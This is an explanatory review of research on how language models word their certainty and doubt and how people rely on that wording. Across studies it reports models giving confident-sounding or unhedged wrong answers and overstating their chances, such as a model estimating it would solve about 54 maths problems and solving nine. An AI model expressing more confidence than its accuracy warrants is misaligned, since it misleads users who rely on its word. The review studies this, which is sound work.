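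Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model interpreted its own phrases consistently. They gave it a number between 0 and 100, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

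### What the words are worth when models use them

A model that interprets a probability word correctly may not use it that way. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements and asked it to choose a phrase, such as "is likely to be", to describe the chance that the next measurement would fall in a certain range. GPT-4 did better than random guessing, but it often chose the same phrase even when a change in the range had changed the probability.

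Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at the words models attach to their own answers. They first compiled human readings of 115 markers from the psychological literature. They then had models answer questions with such markers, and fitted a score to each marker so that the scores would predict which answers were right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

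| Marker | Human reading | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| "confident" | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The scores are safer to read as a ranking. They run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they were rescaled, and some markers probably appeared too rarely for a reliable estimate. The zero for "likely" can't plausibly mean that every such answer was wrong. Even so, GPT-4o's wording would mislead an ordinary reader, who would trust "very likely" far more than "I think" when the model's record on these questions suggests the reverse.

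Human readings of a model's confidence words usually helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Duan and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer sounded more confident, by these readings, than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and the human readings beat this in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the figure was 41%, so readers would have done slightly better by reversing their usual interpretation. Replacing the human readings with scores fitted to GPT-4o's own answers raised the figure to around 60%. A person who relies on a model for several subjects would therefore have to learn how to interpret its confidence words in each.

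### The same hedge in another language

The experiments above mostly concern English. In 2025 Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou studied the words models produce and how people respond to them in other languages as well. They put 7,494 multiple-choice questions, in parallel English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin versions, to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Sample answers in the prompt showed the models how to include a marker of certainty or doubt. Native or near-native speakers rated the certainty of the models' phrases from 1 to 7, and the researchers sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong.

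Overall, GPT-4o was wrong in 15.22% of its strongly marked answers, Llama 70B in 39.15% and Llama 8B in 49.04%. Weakeners were the majority of markers in Japanese, while strong markers made up 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English. These differences broadly match what linguists had documented about how speakers of these languages hedge.

Similar phrases also fell into different categories across languages. "I think it is X" counted as moderate in French and German but weak in Japanese. "It is probably X" counted as weak in German and moderate in French. A developer who translates an English hedge literally could therefore change how certain the answer sounds.

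These rates are approximate, because the researchers classified most of the answers with software that agreed with human raters about 78% of the time. The models also often left out the marker they were instructed to include. GPT-4o included one in 29% of English answers and 89% of French ones, and Llama 8B in only about 1% of Mandarin answers, so comparisons between languages may partly reflect which questions got a marked answer.

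For the second half of the study, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual participants per language to compare French, German and Japanese with English. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak markers. Participants saw a geography question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer. As in the earlier trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, they chose between using the AI's answer and looking it up later. Each participant did this 30 times in English and 30 times in the other language, which let the researchers compare the same person's choices across languages.

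The table combines the results. Overreliance risk is the probability that a strongly marked answer is wrong multiplied by the probability that a person relies on a strong marker.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relying on strong markers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly marked answers that were wrong: GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 70B | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
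| Llama 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Overreliance risk: GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 70B | 24% | 23% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

Llama 8B's confident-sounding answers in German were wrong about as often as random guesses among four options. GPT-4o's risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, partly because it made confident errors more often in Japanese and partly because people relied more on its confident wording.

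The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this may not protect Japanese readers, because participants also relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese, including the weak ones. This is probably because Japanese speakers often hedge for reasons other than doubt, so listeners learn less from a hedge about how sure the speaker is.

An invented example shows how this can cancel the benefit of extra hedging. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in each language, and 40% of both its strongly marked and its hedged answers are wrong. In English, it hedges half of its answers, and people rely on 65% of the strong answers and 20% of the hedged ones, so they accept 17 wrong answers. In Japanese, it hedges 70% of its answers. If people responded to the markers as they do in English, they would accept only about 13 wrong answers. But if they relied on 80% of the strong answers and 35% of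 the hedged ones, they would accept about 19.

The example includes the hedged answers, which the study's risk measure leaves out. That measure gives the danger of a strongly marked answer once someone has received it, regardless of how often such answers occur. The study therefore shows that extra hedging protects Japanese readers less than English readers' behaviour would suggest, but it doesn't establish that Japanese users accept more wrong answers overall.

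### Why no wording suits every reader

Suppose that a model is right with probability $p$ when it uses a certain phrase, and that each reader takes the phrase to mean some probability $r$. If $\bar r$ is the average reading, then the average squared error across readers is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-p)^2\right] = (\bar r - p)^2 + \text{Var}(r)$$

A developer can reduce the first term by choosing a phrase whose average reading matches the model's accuracy. The second term, the disagreement between readers, remains even if the average is exactly right.

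A model might be right 70% of the time when it says "probably", while three readers take the word to mean 50%, 70% and 90%. If the stakes call for relying only on answers that are more than 80% likely to be right, the reader who takes it to mean 90% will rely on answers that need checking. A weaker phrase would help that reader, but the one who already takes "probably" to mean 50% would underestimate the model's accuracy even more.

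Developers can limit the disagreement by favouring phrases that most people understand alike, but those phrases lie near the ends and in the middle of the probability scale, and many uncertain answers fall in between. A system could also learn what each user means by "probably", which is more promising because people are fairly consistent in how they read a phrase. However, a meaning learned from questions about rain might not apply to questions about medicine, since the weather forecasters' reading of "chance" changed with the subject.

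### Would numbers solve the problem?

Models could say "70%" instead of "probably", so that listeners would not have to translate words into numbers, which causes much of the disagreement. The evidence suggests that this would help, but that people would still not all read the answer alike. Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment by Shapiro and Wallsten, who had people mark the lowest and highest position that a stated probability could occupy on an unnumbered scale. People marked narrower ranges for numbers than for words, but they still marked a range rather than a single point. In a French study of children and adolescents by Mullet and Rivet, ratings of phrases such as "one-in-four chance" varied about as much as ratings of verbal phrases. The subject under discussion also affected how people read numbers, as it does with words.

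A common compromise is to keep the words and publish a table of what they mean, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to put numbers on the probability terms in sentences from the 2007 report. Their numbers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when they could consult those definitions. Printing the range in brackets next to each phrase works better, though in one test it raised agreement with the official definitions only from 27% to 40%. A chatbot that defined "likely" in a glossary on its help page would probably be understood no better than the IPCC.

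Numbers have drawbacks too. Budescu and Wallsten argue that a statement of probability should be no more precise than the uncertainty behind it, and "73%" suggests a precision that few answers justify. Kent abandoned his eleven-step scale for much the same reason. A range such as "60% to 80%" avoids this problem by showing how rough the estimate is.

In terms of the formula above, numbers mainly reduce the disagreement between readers. They don't make the model's estimate more accurate, so a model that gives "90%" for answers that are right 60% of the time misleads everyone who takes the number at face value. But numbers make the error easier to establish, because anyone who collects enough "90%" answers can check how many were right. If the model uses "very likely" instead, its developer can always claim that readers took the phrase too strongly.

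## Do models sound surer than they should?

The safety argument starts from the claim that the certainty in models' words is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Zhou and her co-authors tested this claim in 2023 on chatbots that newer ones have since replaced. Later researchers found the same fault in newer models, but its size depends heavily on the task, and a few recent models express less confidence than their accuracy justifies.

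### The 2023 audit

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models between June and November 2023: three from OpenAI, including GPT-4, three from Anthropic's Claude series and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They asked each model 284 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and used 49 prompts for each question, for a total of 125,244 queries. One prompt contained only the question and its options. Another 8 added an instruction to reason step by step, 24 added an instruction to show how certain the model was, and 16 added both.

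The researchers read the answers, listed the markers and wrote search patterns to catch the same phrases elsewhere. They checked samples of 100 by hand and repeated the process for six rounds, until the patterns were more than 90% accurate. The final list had 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

With the bare prompt, only 5% of answers contained a marker. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the share to 16%, and asking them to express their certainty raised it to 65%. Across all prompts except the bare one, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% had a weakener. Most of the other marked answers used phrases that fell between the two. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners, while two small models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used more weakeners.

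Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. Wrong answers with a strengthener made up roughly 9% of all answers and 17% of all wrong answers, which implies that about 45% of all answers were right. Answers with a strengthener were therefore about 8 points more likely to be right than answers overall, and answers with a weakener about 13 points less likely.

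The models' expressions of certainty were somewhat informative, and their expressions of doubt rather more so, but the models expressed too much certainty. In the human readings that Duan and colleagues compiled, "confident" means about 90%, and a reader who took a strengthener that way in 2023 would have been wrong nearly half the time.

Most of these answers came from prompts that required a marker, including one with the instruction to include "a hedge or a strengthener". A model given that instruction may add "I'm confident" to an answer it would otherwise have stated plainly. The 20% and 14% therefore show what models did on request, and people using them in 2023 would mostly have seen plain statements. This weakens the finding that models favour strengtheners over weakeners, but it does little to defend their wording, because a wrong answer stated plainly carries no warning either.

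The other objection is that few people give a chatbot four options. A model that guesses among four will be right a quarter of the time, and the options may suggest an answer it would not have produced unaided. Testing how models word their answers in ordinary use requires open questions and prompts that don't mention confidence.

### Open questions and no request for markers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. They asked the models 142 factual questions without multiple-choice options and told them to answer "accurately and concisely", without mentioning confidence. Two of the researchers then sorted the answers into those with a hedge such as "I think" or "might", those with an assertive word such as "definitely",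 and a middle group of mostly plain statements.

Each question also had a version that left out its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of these incomplete questions and answered the rest.

The table covers both versions. Its counts follow from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

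| Wording | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 200 | 128 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 969 | 390 | 40% |

About three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge, so a reader who looked up only the hedged answers would catch 128 errors and believe 390. As in 2023, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones. But hedges were so rare, and so often attached to right answers, that wording hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer sounded surer than a randomly chosen wrong one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half; guessing would give 50%.

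The models sounded overconfident because they left out hedges. Only 2% of their wrong answers used an assertive word, so a test that counted only such words would have detected little overconfidence.

Models' overconfidence is clearest when a question leaves out information needed to answer it. For example, a model asked to name a chief's tribe has to guess which chief is meant if the question doesn't make that clear. The models got 52% of their answers to incomplete questions wrong, against 39% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

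This answers fairly well the complaint that Zhou and colleagues had asked for the markers. It only partly answers the complaint about exam questions, because 49 of the 142 questions were MMLU items with the options removed, and 14 of those made no sense without them. Error rates fell when Sadi and colleagues dropped the 14, but the models still made considerably more errors on incomplete questions.

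Three quarters is probably a little high. The raters put "likely" in the middle group, so some answers counted as unhedged did contain a mild warning, and the instruction to be concise may have discouraged other warnings. The raters agreed only moderately about wording on their first attempt but perfectly after rereading their definitions and scoring again, which suggests that what counts as a hedge is partly a matter of convention.

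Google's Gemma 3 27B left 81% of its wrong answers unhedged, while the newer Gemma 4 31B left 61%. This suggests that a developer can change this behaviour from one generation to the next, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Do models have a code of their own?

Models might still use their markers consistently, in a private code that people could learn. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, published in May 2026, Gabrielle Liu and Arman Cohan of Yale University tested this possibility by calculating what they call marker internal confidence. This is the average intrinsic confidence of a model in the sentences where it uses a given marker:

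$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{|T_E|}\sum_{t \in T_E}\text{conf}(t)$$

Here $T_E$ is the group of sentences that contain the marker $E$ in the model's answers to one set of questions, $|T_E|$ is the number of those sentences, and $\text{conf}(t)$ is the model's intrinsic confidence in sentence $t$, estimated by resampling. If a model uses "likely" in four sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the marker's internal confidence is their mean, 0.85.

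Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They prompted the models to give a short answer with at most one marker per sentence "when uncertain", which encouraged hedges without requiring one in every sentence. They treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

They then tested how well a marker's value predicts the model's confidence in sentences not used to calculate it. The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models when the new sentences answered questions from the same set, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they answered questions from a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned exactly what its phrases stand for on one set of questions would misjudge its confidence on another by 26 percentage points on average.

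Much of the change in a marker's value seems to come from how difficult the questions are. For GPT-5, the correlation between a marker's value on a set of questions and the model's accuracy on that set averaged 0.63. The same phrase tends to go with high confidence on easy sets of questions and lower confidence on hard ones.

A model can have a small error because all its markers go with nearly the same confidence. That confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn almost nothing from the choice of phrase. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 on the same set and 0.12 on a different one, but its markers' values barely differed, with a standard deviation of only about 8% of the average within a set of questions.

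A model might still keep its markers in a stable order, so that "probably" always goes with more confidence than "possibly" even if both values drift. At first sight most models did. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers on every set of questions and correlated the rankings between sets, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. But the result changed for most of the models when they excluded sentences with no hedge:

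| Model | Rank correlation, all sentences | Hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

For four of these models, much of the apparent order came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Qwen3-32B was reliably surer when it left the hedge out, but the order of its hedges on one subject did little to predict their order on another. The smallest model in the table is an exception, and the study doesn't explain why. Some of the drop may be noise, since removing one marker leaves fewer to rank.

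Measures that rely on human readings can't distinguish a model that uses hedges consistently, but with its own meanings, from one that uses them at random, because both score poorly. Liu and Cohan found that most of the models they tested were closer to random, at least when comparing one hedge with another across subjects. However, their measure compares a model's words with how consistent its answers are, not with whether they are correct, so it can't show by itself whether a model sounds surer than it should.

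### Confidence in written-out reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Readers may use the trace's tone to judge how much to trust the answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a June 2026 study by Areeb Gani and colleagues at Yale, compares that tone with the models' intrinsic confidence at each step.

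The researchers used seven models and five sets of questions, with between 756 and 1,000 questions from each set in the main experiments. Another model scored the decisiveness of each step from 0 to 1, and on short texts its scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings. Because nobody agrees on how to measure intrinsic confidence in a long trace, the researchers estimated it in three ways:

- From token probabilities. The estimate is high when the model gives most of the probability to a few possible next words.
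- From hidden states, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. This estimate carries earlier doubts forward: if $q_i$ is the confidence in step $i$ alone, the running estimate is $p_i = \delta q_i + (1-\delta)p_{i-1}$, where $\delta$ sets the weight of the current step.
- From resampling. The researchers kept the trace up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

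The main results cover DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model that learned from the reasoning of a larger one, and QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team:

| Question set | R1-8B: answers right | R1-8B: decisiveness | QwQ-32B: answers right | QwQ-32B: decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| MuSR (multi-step puzzles) | 64% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.54 |
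| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B was right on 76% of the legal questions and 6% of the hardest expert questions, but its reasoning sounded equally decisive on both. QwQ-32B sounded a little more doubtful on the hardest questions, but its decisiveness fell far less than its accuracy did. On three of the five question sets, its decisiveness was below its accuracy.

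In the two columns for each model, decisiveness is averaged over all the steps, while accuracy concerns only the final answer. A failed attempt at a hard problem may contain many correct steps that justify a confident tone. Comparing question sets is therefore safer than relying on the gap between decisiveness and accuracy in any one row. A reader could not have told from the tone of DeepSeek-R1-8B's working that it was failing almost every question in the hardest set.

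The match between tone and intrinsic confidence depended on how that confidence was estimated. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only at 0.10 with the estimate from resampling. Gani and colleagues conclude that no single estimate captures a reasoning model's uncertainty. The same caution should apply to marker internal confidence, which relies on resampling alone. However, resampling a short answer is simpler than resampling one step in a long argument.

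### Models released since summer 2026

In most tests of the newest models, the model gives its confidence as a percentage rather than in words such as "probably". The percentage is still a claim about how sure the model is, but it is indirect evidence about wording. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats epistemic markers, abstention and numeric scores as three separate expressions of confidence, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

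The results vary widely. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares models available in June 2026 with newer ones from July. Most of the June models were overconfident. The worst, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, stated an average confidence of 87.5% but was right 58.3% of the time. The leading July models were close to calibrated, and their confidence also separated right judgments from wrong ones better than any June model's did.

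Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values off charts and state their confidence from 0 to 100. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers models that judged whether other text contained hallucinations. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, after it had estimated its chance of solving each one.

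The last column below is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. A positive number means overconfidence.

| Task | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-made portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.8 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | −7.8 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.5 |
| Naming an author | Claude Opus 5.5 | −2 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | +3 |
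| | Gemini 4 Argon | +7.5 |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +38 |
| Judging hallucinations | GPT-6 Sol | +16 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | +18 |
| Solving open mathematical problems | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | +51 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is almost perfectly calibrated on portraits and charts, while the Ultra version was overconfident by 51 points in mathematics. Overconfidence therefore does not seem to be a fixed property of a model. In the study of hallucination judges, the choice of data set explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence between tests, and the choice of model only 15%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found that overconfidence depended on the task, in much weaker models. On a hard ten-option exam, those models got between 16% and 29% right, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points too high.

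An easy task can also make a model look well calibrated. In the chart test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time, so it had little room to be overconfident. When Sánchez had the same models search a folder of invented financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 83%, and to 79% once he added irrelevant files. He reports that the models stated the same confidence here whether they were right or wrong. He worked alone and used only 41 questions, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

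GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 mathematics problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Khaitan and colleagues discarded 13 of them, eight because they already had solutions. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine. If its estimates are partly noise, choosing problems this way favors those it happened to overrate, and a random sample would probably show a smaller gap.

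Yet those estimates were useful for ranking the problems, and a mathematician who started with the highest-rated ones would have saved effort. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models' confidence was related to their accuracy in judging an author's age. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence also varied a good deal between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had produced it.

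### Signs of too much doubt

If developers have responded to complaints about overconfidence, some newer models may now hedge too much. The table above gives this idea modest support. Anthropic's Claude models understated their confidence by 2 to 8 points in all three tasks where they appear. These gaps are small compared with the largest cases of overconfidence, and they concern confidence stated as a number. A model that reports 89% confidence when it is right 97% of the time could still word its answers firmly.

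Reasoning models provide stronger evidence that a model's wording can become more doubtful without a matching drop in its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with versions that other researchers had trained further on two million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On the graduate-level questions, the traces grew from about 800 tokens to between 7,000 and 8,000, and they contained more hesitation, self-questioning and self-correction. Llama's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and Qwen's from 0.96 to 0.58. But Llama's intrinsic confidence rose slightly on both estimates, while Qwen's rose on one and fell moderately on the other.

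This is excessive hedging by the faithfulness standard, though it may be an improvement by the accuracy standard. The comparison doesn't include these models' accuracy, but the two stronger reasoning models in the main experiment answered only 40% and 47% of the same kind of question correctly. If the retrained Llama did no better, a decisiveness of 0.46 would match its accuracy far better than 0.80 did. The models would then have learned a suitable amount of hedging by imitation, and there would be no reason to expect them to hedge less on questions they could answer easily.

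Some of the results on marker internal confidence may also reflect models sounding less sure than they are. For two models, Liu and Cohan compared each marker's internal confidence with how decisive the marker sounds to people. The mismatch tended to be larger for markers with high internal confidence. They suspect that models use these markers automatically, whatever their actual confidence. But when a model's confidence is close to 1, its wording can only be far off by sounding too weak, so part of the mismatch is probably needless hedging.

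Even so, overconfidence seems to be more common than excessive doubt in ordinary question answering. Of the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, roughly 70 were right but hedged, while 390 were wrong and unhedged.

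## How people act on a model's certainty and doubt

In the tests of open questions, most wrong answers came without a hedge. How much this matters depends on whether people use a model's tone to decide what to check. In experiments, people closely follow a model's expressions of certainty and doubt, and they treat an answer with neither almost exactly like one the model calls certain. Records of real conversations show a much weaker link between a model's hedges and what users do next.

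### The Marvin game

In autumn 2023 Zhou and colleagues had people in the United States play a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The researchers asked only for the capitals of countries that rank among the hardest on an online quiz site, so that participants would have to rely mostly on Marvin's wording.

In the simplest version, 25 people each saw 106 questions together with the start of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later. They never saw an answer, so their choices mostly reflect the wording. They relied on 89.4% of replies with a strengthener, 86.3% of plain statements and 9.5% of replies with a weakener. Some of the phrases in between split the group:

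| Start of Marvin's reply | People relying on it |
|---|---|
| "I know it's" | 100% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The full list includes "I am not confident, maybe it's" twice, at 0% and at 8%, which gives some idea of the noise. "Likely" probably ranked above "very likely" by chance, since the difference was only three people.

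The low figure for "It is probable" is harder to attribute to chance. People generally take "probable" to mean well over 50%, yet three quarters of the participants would rather have looked the answer up. Apparently many people want much better than even odds before they rely on an answer. This version of the game had no points to win or lose, so it can't show whether their caution was excessive.

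### When the model gives no sign either way

The result for plain statements matters most for the safety argument, because models seldom use strengtheners unless a prompt asks for markers. If only strengtheners persuaded people, overconfident language would be a rare problem.

But in the Marvin game, adding a strengthener to a plain statement raised reliance by only about three points, while adding a weakener cut it by 77. A developer would therefore change people's behaviour very little by removing every "I'm certain" from a model's answers, but could change it a lot by adding "I'm not sure" to the doubtful ones.

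Sadi and colleagues collected about 390 wrong answers with no hedge and 128 with one. If people relied on these answers at the rates from the Marvin game, they would accept about 337 of the unhedged errors and 12 of the hedged ones. The figure of 12 is probably too low, because many hedges are milder than "I'm not sure, maybe it's". At the 44% rate for "I think it's", people would accept 56 of the hedged errors, and six out of every seven errors they accepted would still be unhedged.

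The calculation assumes that people treat a plain statement from a chatbot as they treated one from Marvin. They may not, because Marvin hedged often, which gave participants good reason to expect a hedge when he was guessing. A chatbot that almost never hedges gives its users no such reason, because it states answers plainly whether or not it is guessing. Users may still rely on it, but perhaps out of habit or because it is usually right, rather than because they infer anything from its wording.

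### What five early errors did

Zhou and colleagues also ran three longer versions of the game, each with 25 new participants and 50 rounds. This time people saw Marvin's whole answer, made their choice, and then learned whether they had chosen well. They gained or lost points as follows:

| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on Marvin | +1 | −1 |
| Look the answer up | 0 | 0 |

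Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so someone who always relied on them would finish with zero points, the same as someone who never did. To finish ahead, people had to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and because the capitals were so obscure, they had to use the markers of certainty or doubt to do it.

For one group, Marvin was calibrated and used strengtheners for right answers and weakeners for wrong ones. These players hardly needed to learn anything, since in the early rounds they already relied on 94% of the answers with strengtheners and 7% of those with weakeners. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%. Overall, they made the right choice 97% of the time.

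In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville", and the underconfident Marvin gave five right answers with weakeners. Both were perfectly calibrated in the last 30 rounds.

| | Right choices, first 20 rounds | Right choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident Marvin | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident Marvin | 66% | 98% |

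In the first 20 rounds, someone who always followed the markers would have scored 75%, so users of the overconfident Marvin did about as well as the markers allowed. Users of the underconfident Marvin did worse, perhaps because the errors made them second-guess markers that were still correct. But they recovered fully once the errors stopped, while users of the overconfident Marvin did not.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that overconfidence can do lasting harm, because people form an early impression of a system and have trouble correcting it. They note that Dhuliawala and others found the same with confidence stated as numbers. However, "lasting" here means over 30 rounds of a single session.

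I estimate that most of the later mistakes were needless look-ups. Users of the overconfident Marvin relied on 9% of answers with weakeners, compared with 3% in what Zhou and colleagues call the control setting. (The 3% fits the calibrated Marvin better, since the figure in the simplest version was 9.5%.) If the 9% held in the last 30 rounds, accepting wrong answers accounts for about 4.5 of the 14 percentage points these users lost. The other 9.5 points must then come from looking up right answers about one time in five.

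These results only partly support the safety argument. While the overconfident Marvin was still making errors, users believed 73% of his confident wrong answers, as the argument predicts. But they also became warier, which limits how long such errors can mislead people. Under the rules of the game, this wariness was a mistake. Marvin's answers with strengtheners had been right 10 times out of 15, so relying on them still gained users a third of a point on average. If a wrong answer had lost them five points instead of one, they would have been right to look up every answer, given the same record.

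### How far the game resembles real use

The wariness depended on participants learning after every round whether Marvin had been right. Users of real chatbots rarely get that feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Vanuatu and accepts Luganville may never find out about the mistake. Without feedback, users of the overconfident Marvin would have had little reason to look up his later answers and no reason to stop believing his errors. People therefore probably lose less trust in an overconfident model than the game suggests, and go on believing it for longer.

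The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, assuming they weren't paying attention. This makes the 97% for the calibrated Marvin higher than it would be for an unselected group. It also complicates the comparison between versions, because some people who played with the overconfident Marvin might have scored badly by trusting him too much, and removing them would hide some of the harm from his overconfidence.

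Other features of the game would make people rely on Marvin more or less than they would in real life. Participants knew that their pay didn't depend on their score, so they had less reason to be careful than someone making a real decision. But looking an answer up took no effort, which would encourage more checking. Participants also knew almost nothing about the subject. A reader who half remembers that the capital is Port Vila can weigh that memory against Marvin's "I'm sure", and would presumably be misled less often.

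I trust the large differences here, such as 90% against 10%, much more than the exact figures. The difference between 86% and 98% in the later rounds is large enough to take seriously, but each group had at most 25 people, so someone ought to repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on the result.

### The same words from a different agent

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues used a similar game to test whether people rely equally on the same phrase in different settings. They ran three experiments in the first half of 2024, with 50 new participants in each. Every participant dealt with at least two agents, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded to different agents. As in the simplest Marvin game, participants saw how a reply began but not the answer.

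In the first experiment, two agents used identical markers, but one opened half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" or "Thank you for the question!" The greetings raised reliance by only 1.68% on average, but they raised the agent's ratings for warmth by 33% and for competence by 8%. The most effective greeting, "I'm happy to help!", raised reliance by 2.87%, while "I'm here to help." made no detectable difference.

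The paper's abstract also reports that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. This figure compares groups of participants, sorted by how they rated the greeting agent against the other one. All the participants had dealt with the same two agents, so a developer can't expect to produce the 30% difference by adding a greeting. People also gave their ratings after playing, so some may have rated an agent as competent because they had relied on it.

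The relationship between perceived competence and reliance also looks tighter between groups than between individuals. The correlation across the groups was 0.96, but averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individuals. In a separate analysis, competence explained 33% of the variance in reliance, a correlation of about 0.57. Warmth explained 7%, and resemblance to a human explained 6%.

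The second experiment varied how confident the agent usually sounded. One agent mixed moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", with strengtheners, and the other mixed the same phrases with weakeners. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time from the confident agent and 57.4% of the time from the hesitant one. (The text of the paper has 49% and 54%, but the gap is the same.) For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20%.

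People seem to judge how confident a phrase is by comparing it with the speaker's other expressions of confidence. "I'm pretty sure" sounds very confident from an agent that keeps saying "I'm not sure", but less so from one that is often "100% certain". A developer therefore can't calibrate a phrase once and reuse it in a model that usually sounds more or less confident. The effect may be weaker for people who use only one chatbot and have no other agent to compare it with.

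People rated the hesitant agent less competent than the confident one (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5), yet they relied more on the hesitant agent's moderate phrases, so perceived competence does not fully explain reliance. Only 39.8% were willing to work with the hesitant agent again, against 74% for the confident one. A company that made its model hedge more might therefore reduce overreliance but lose customers.

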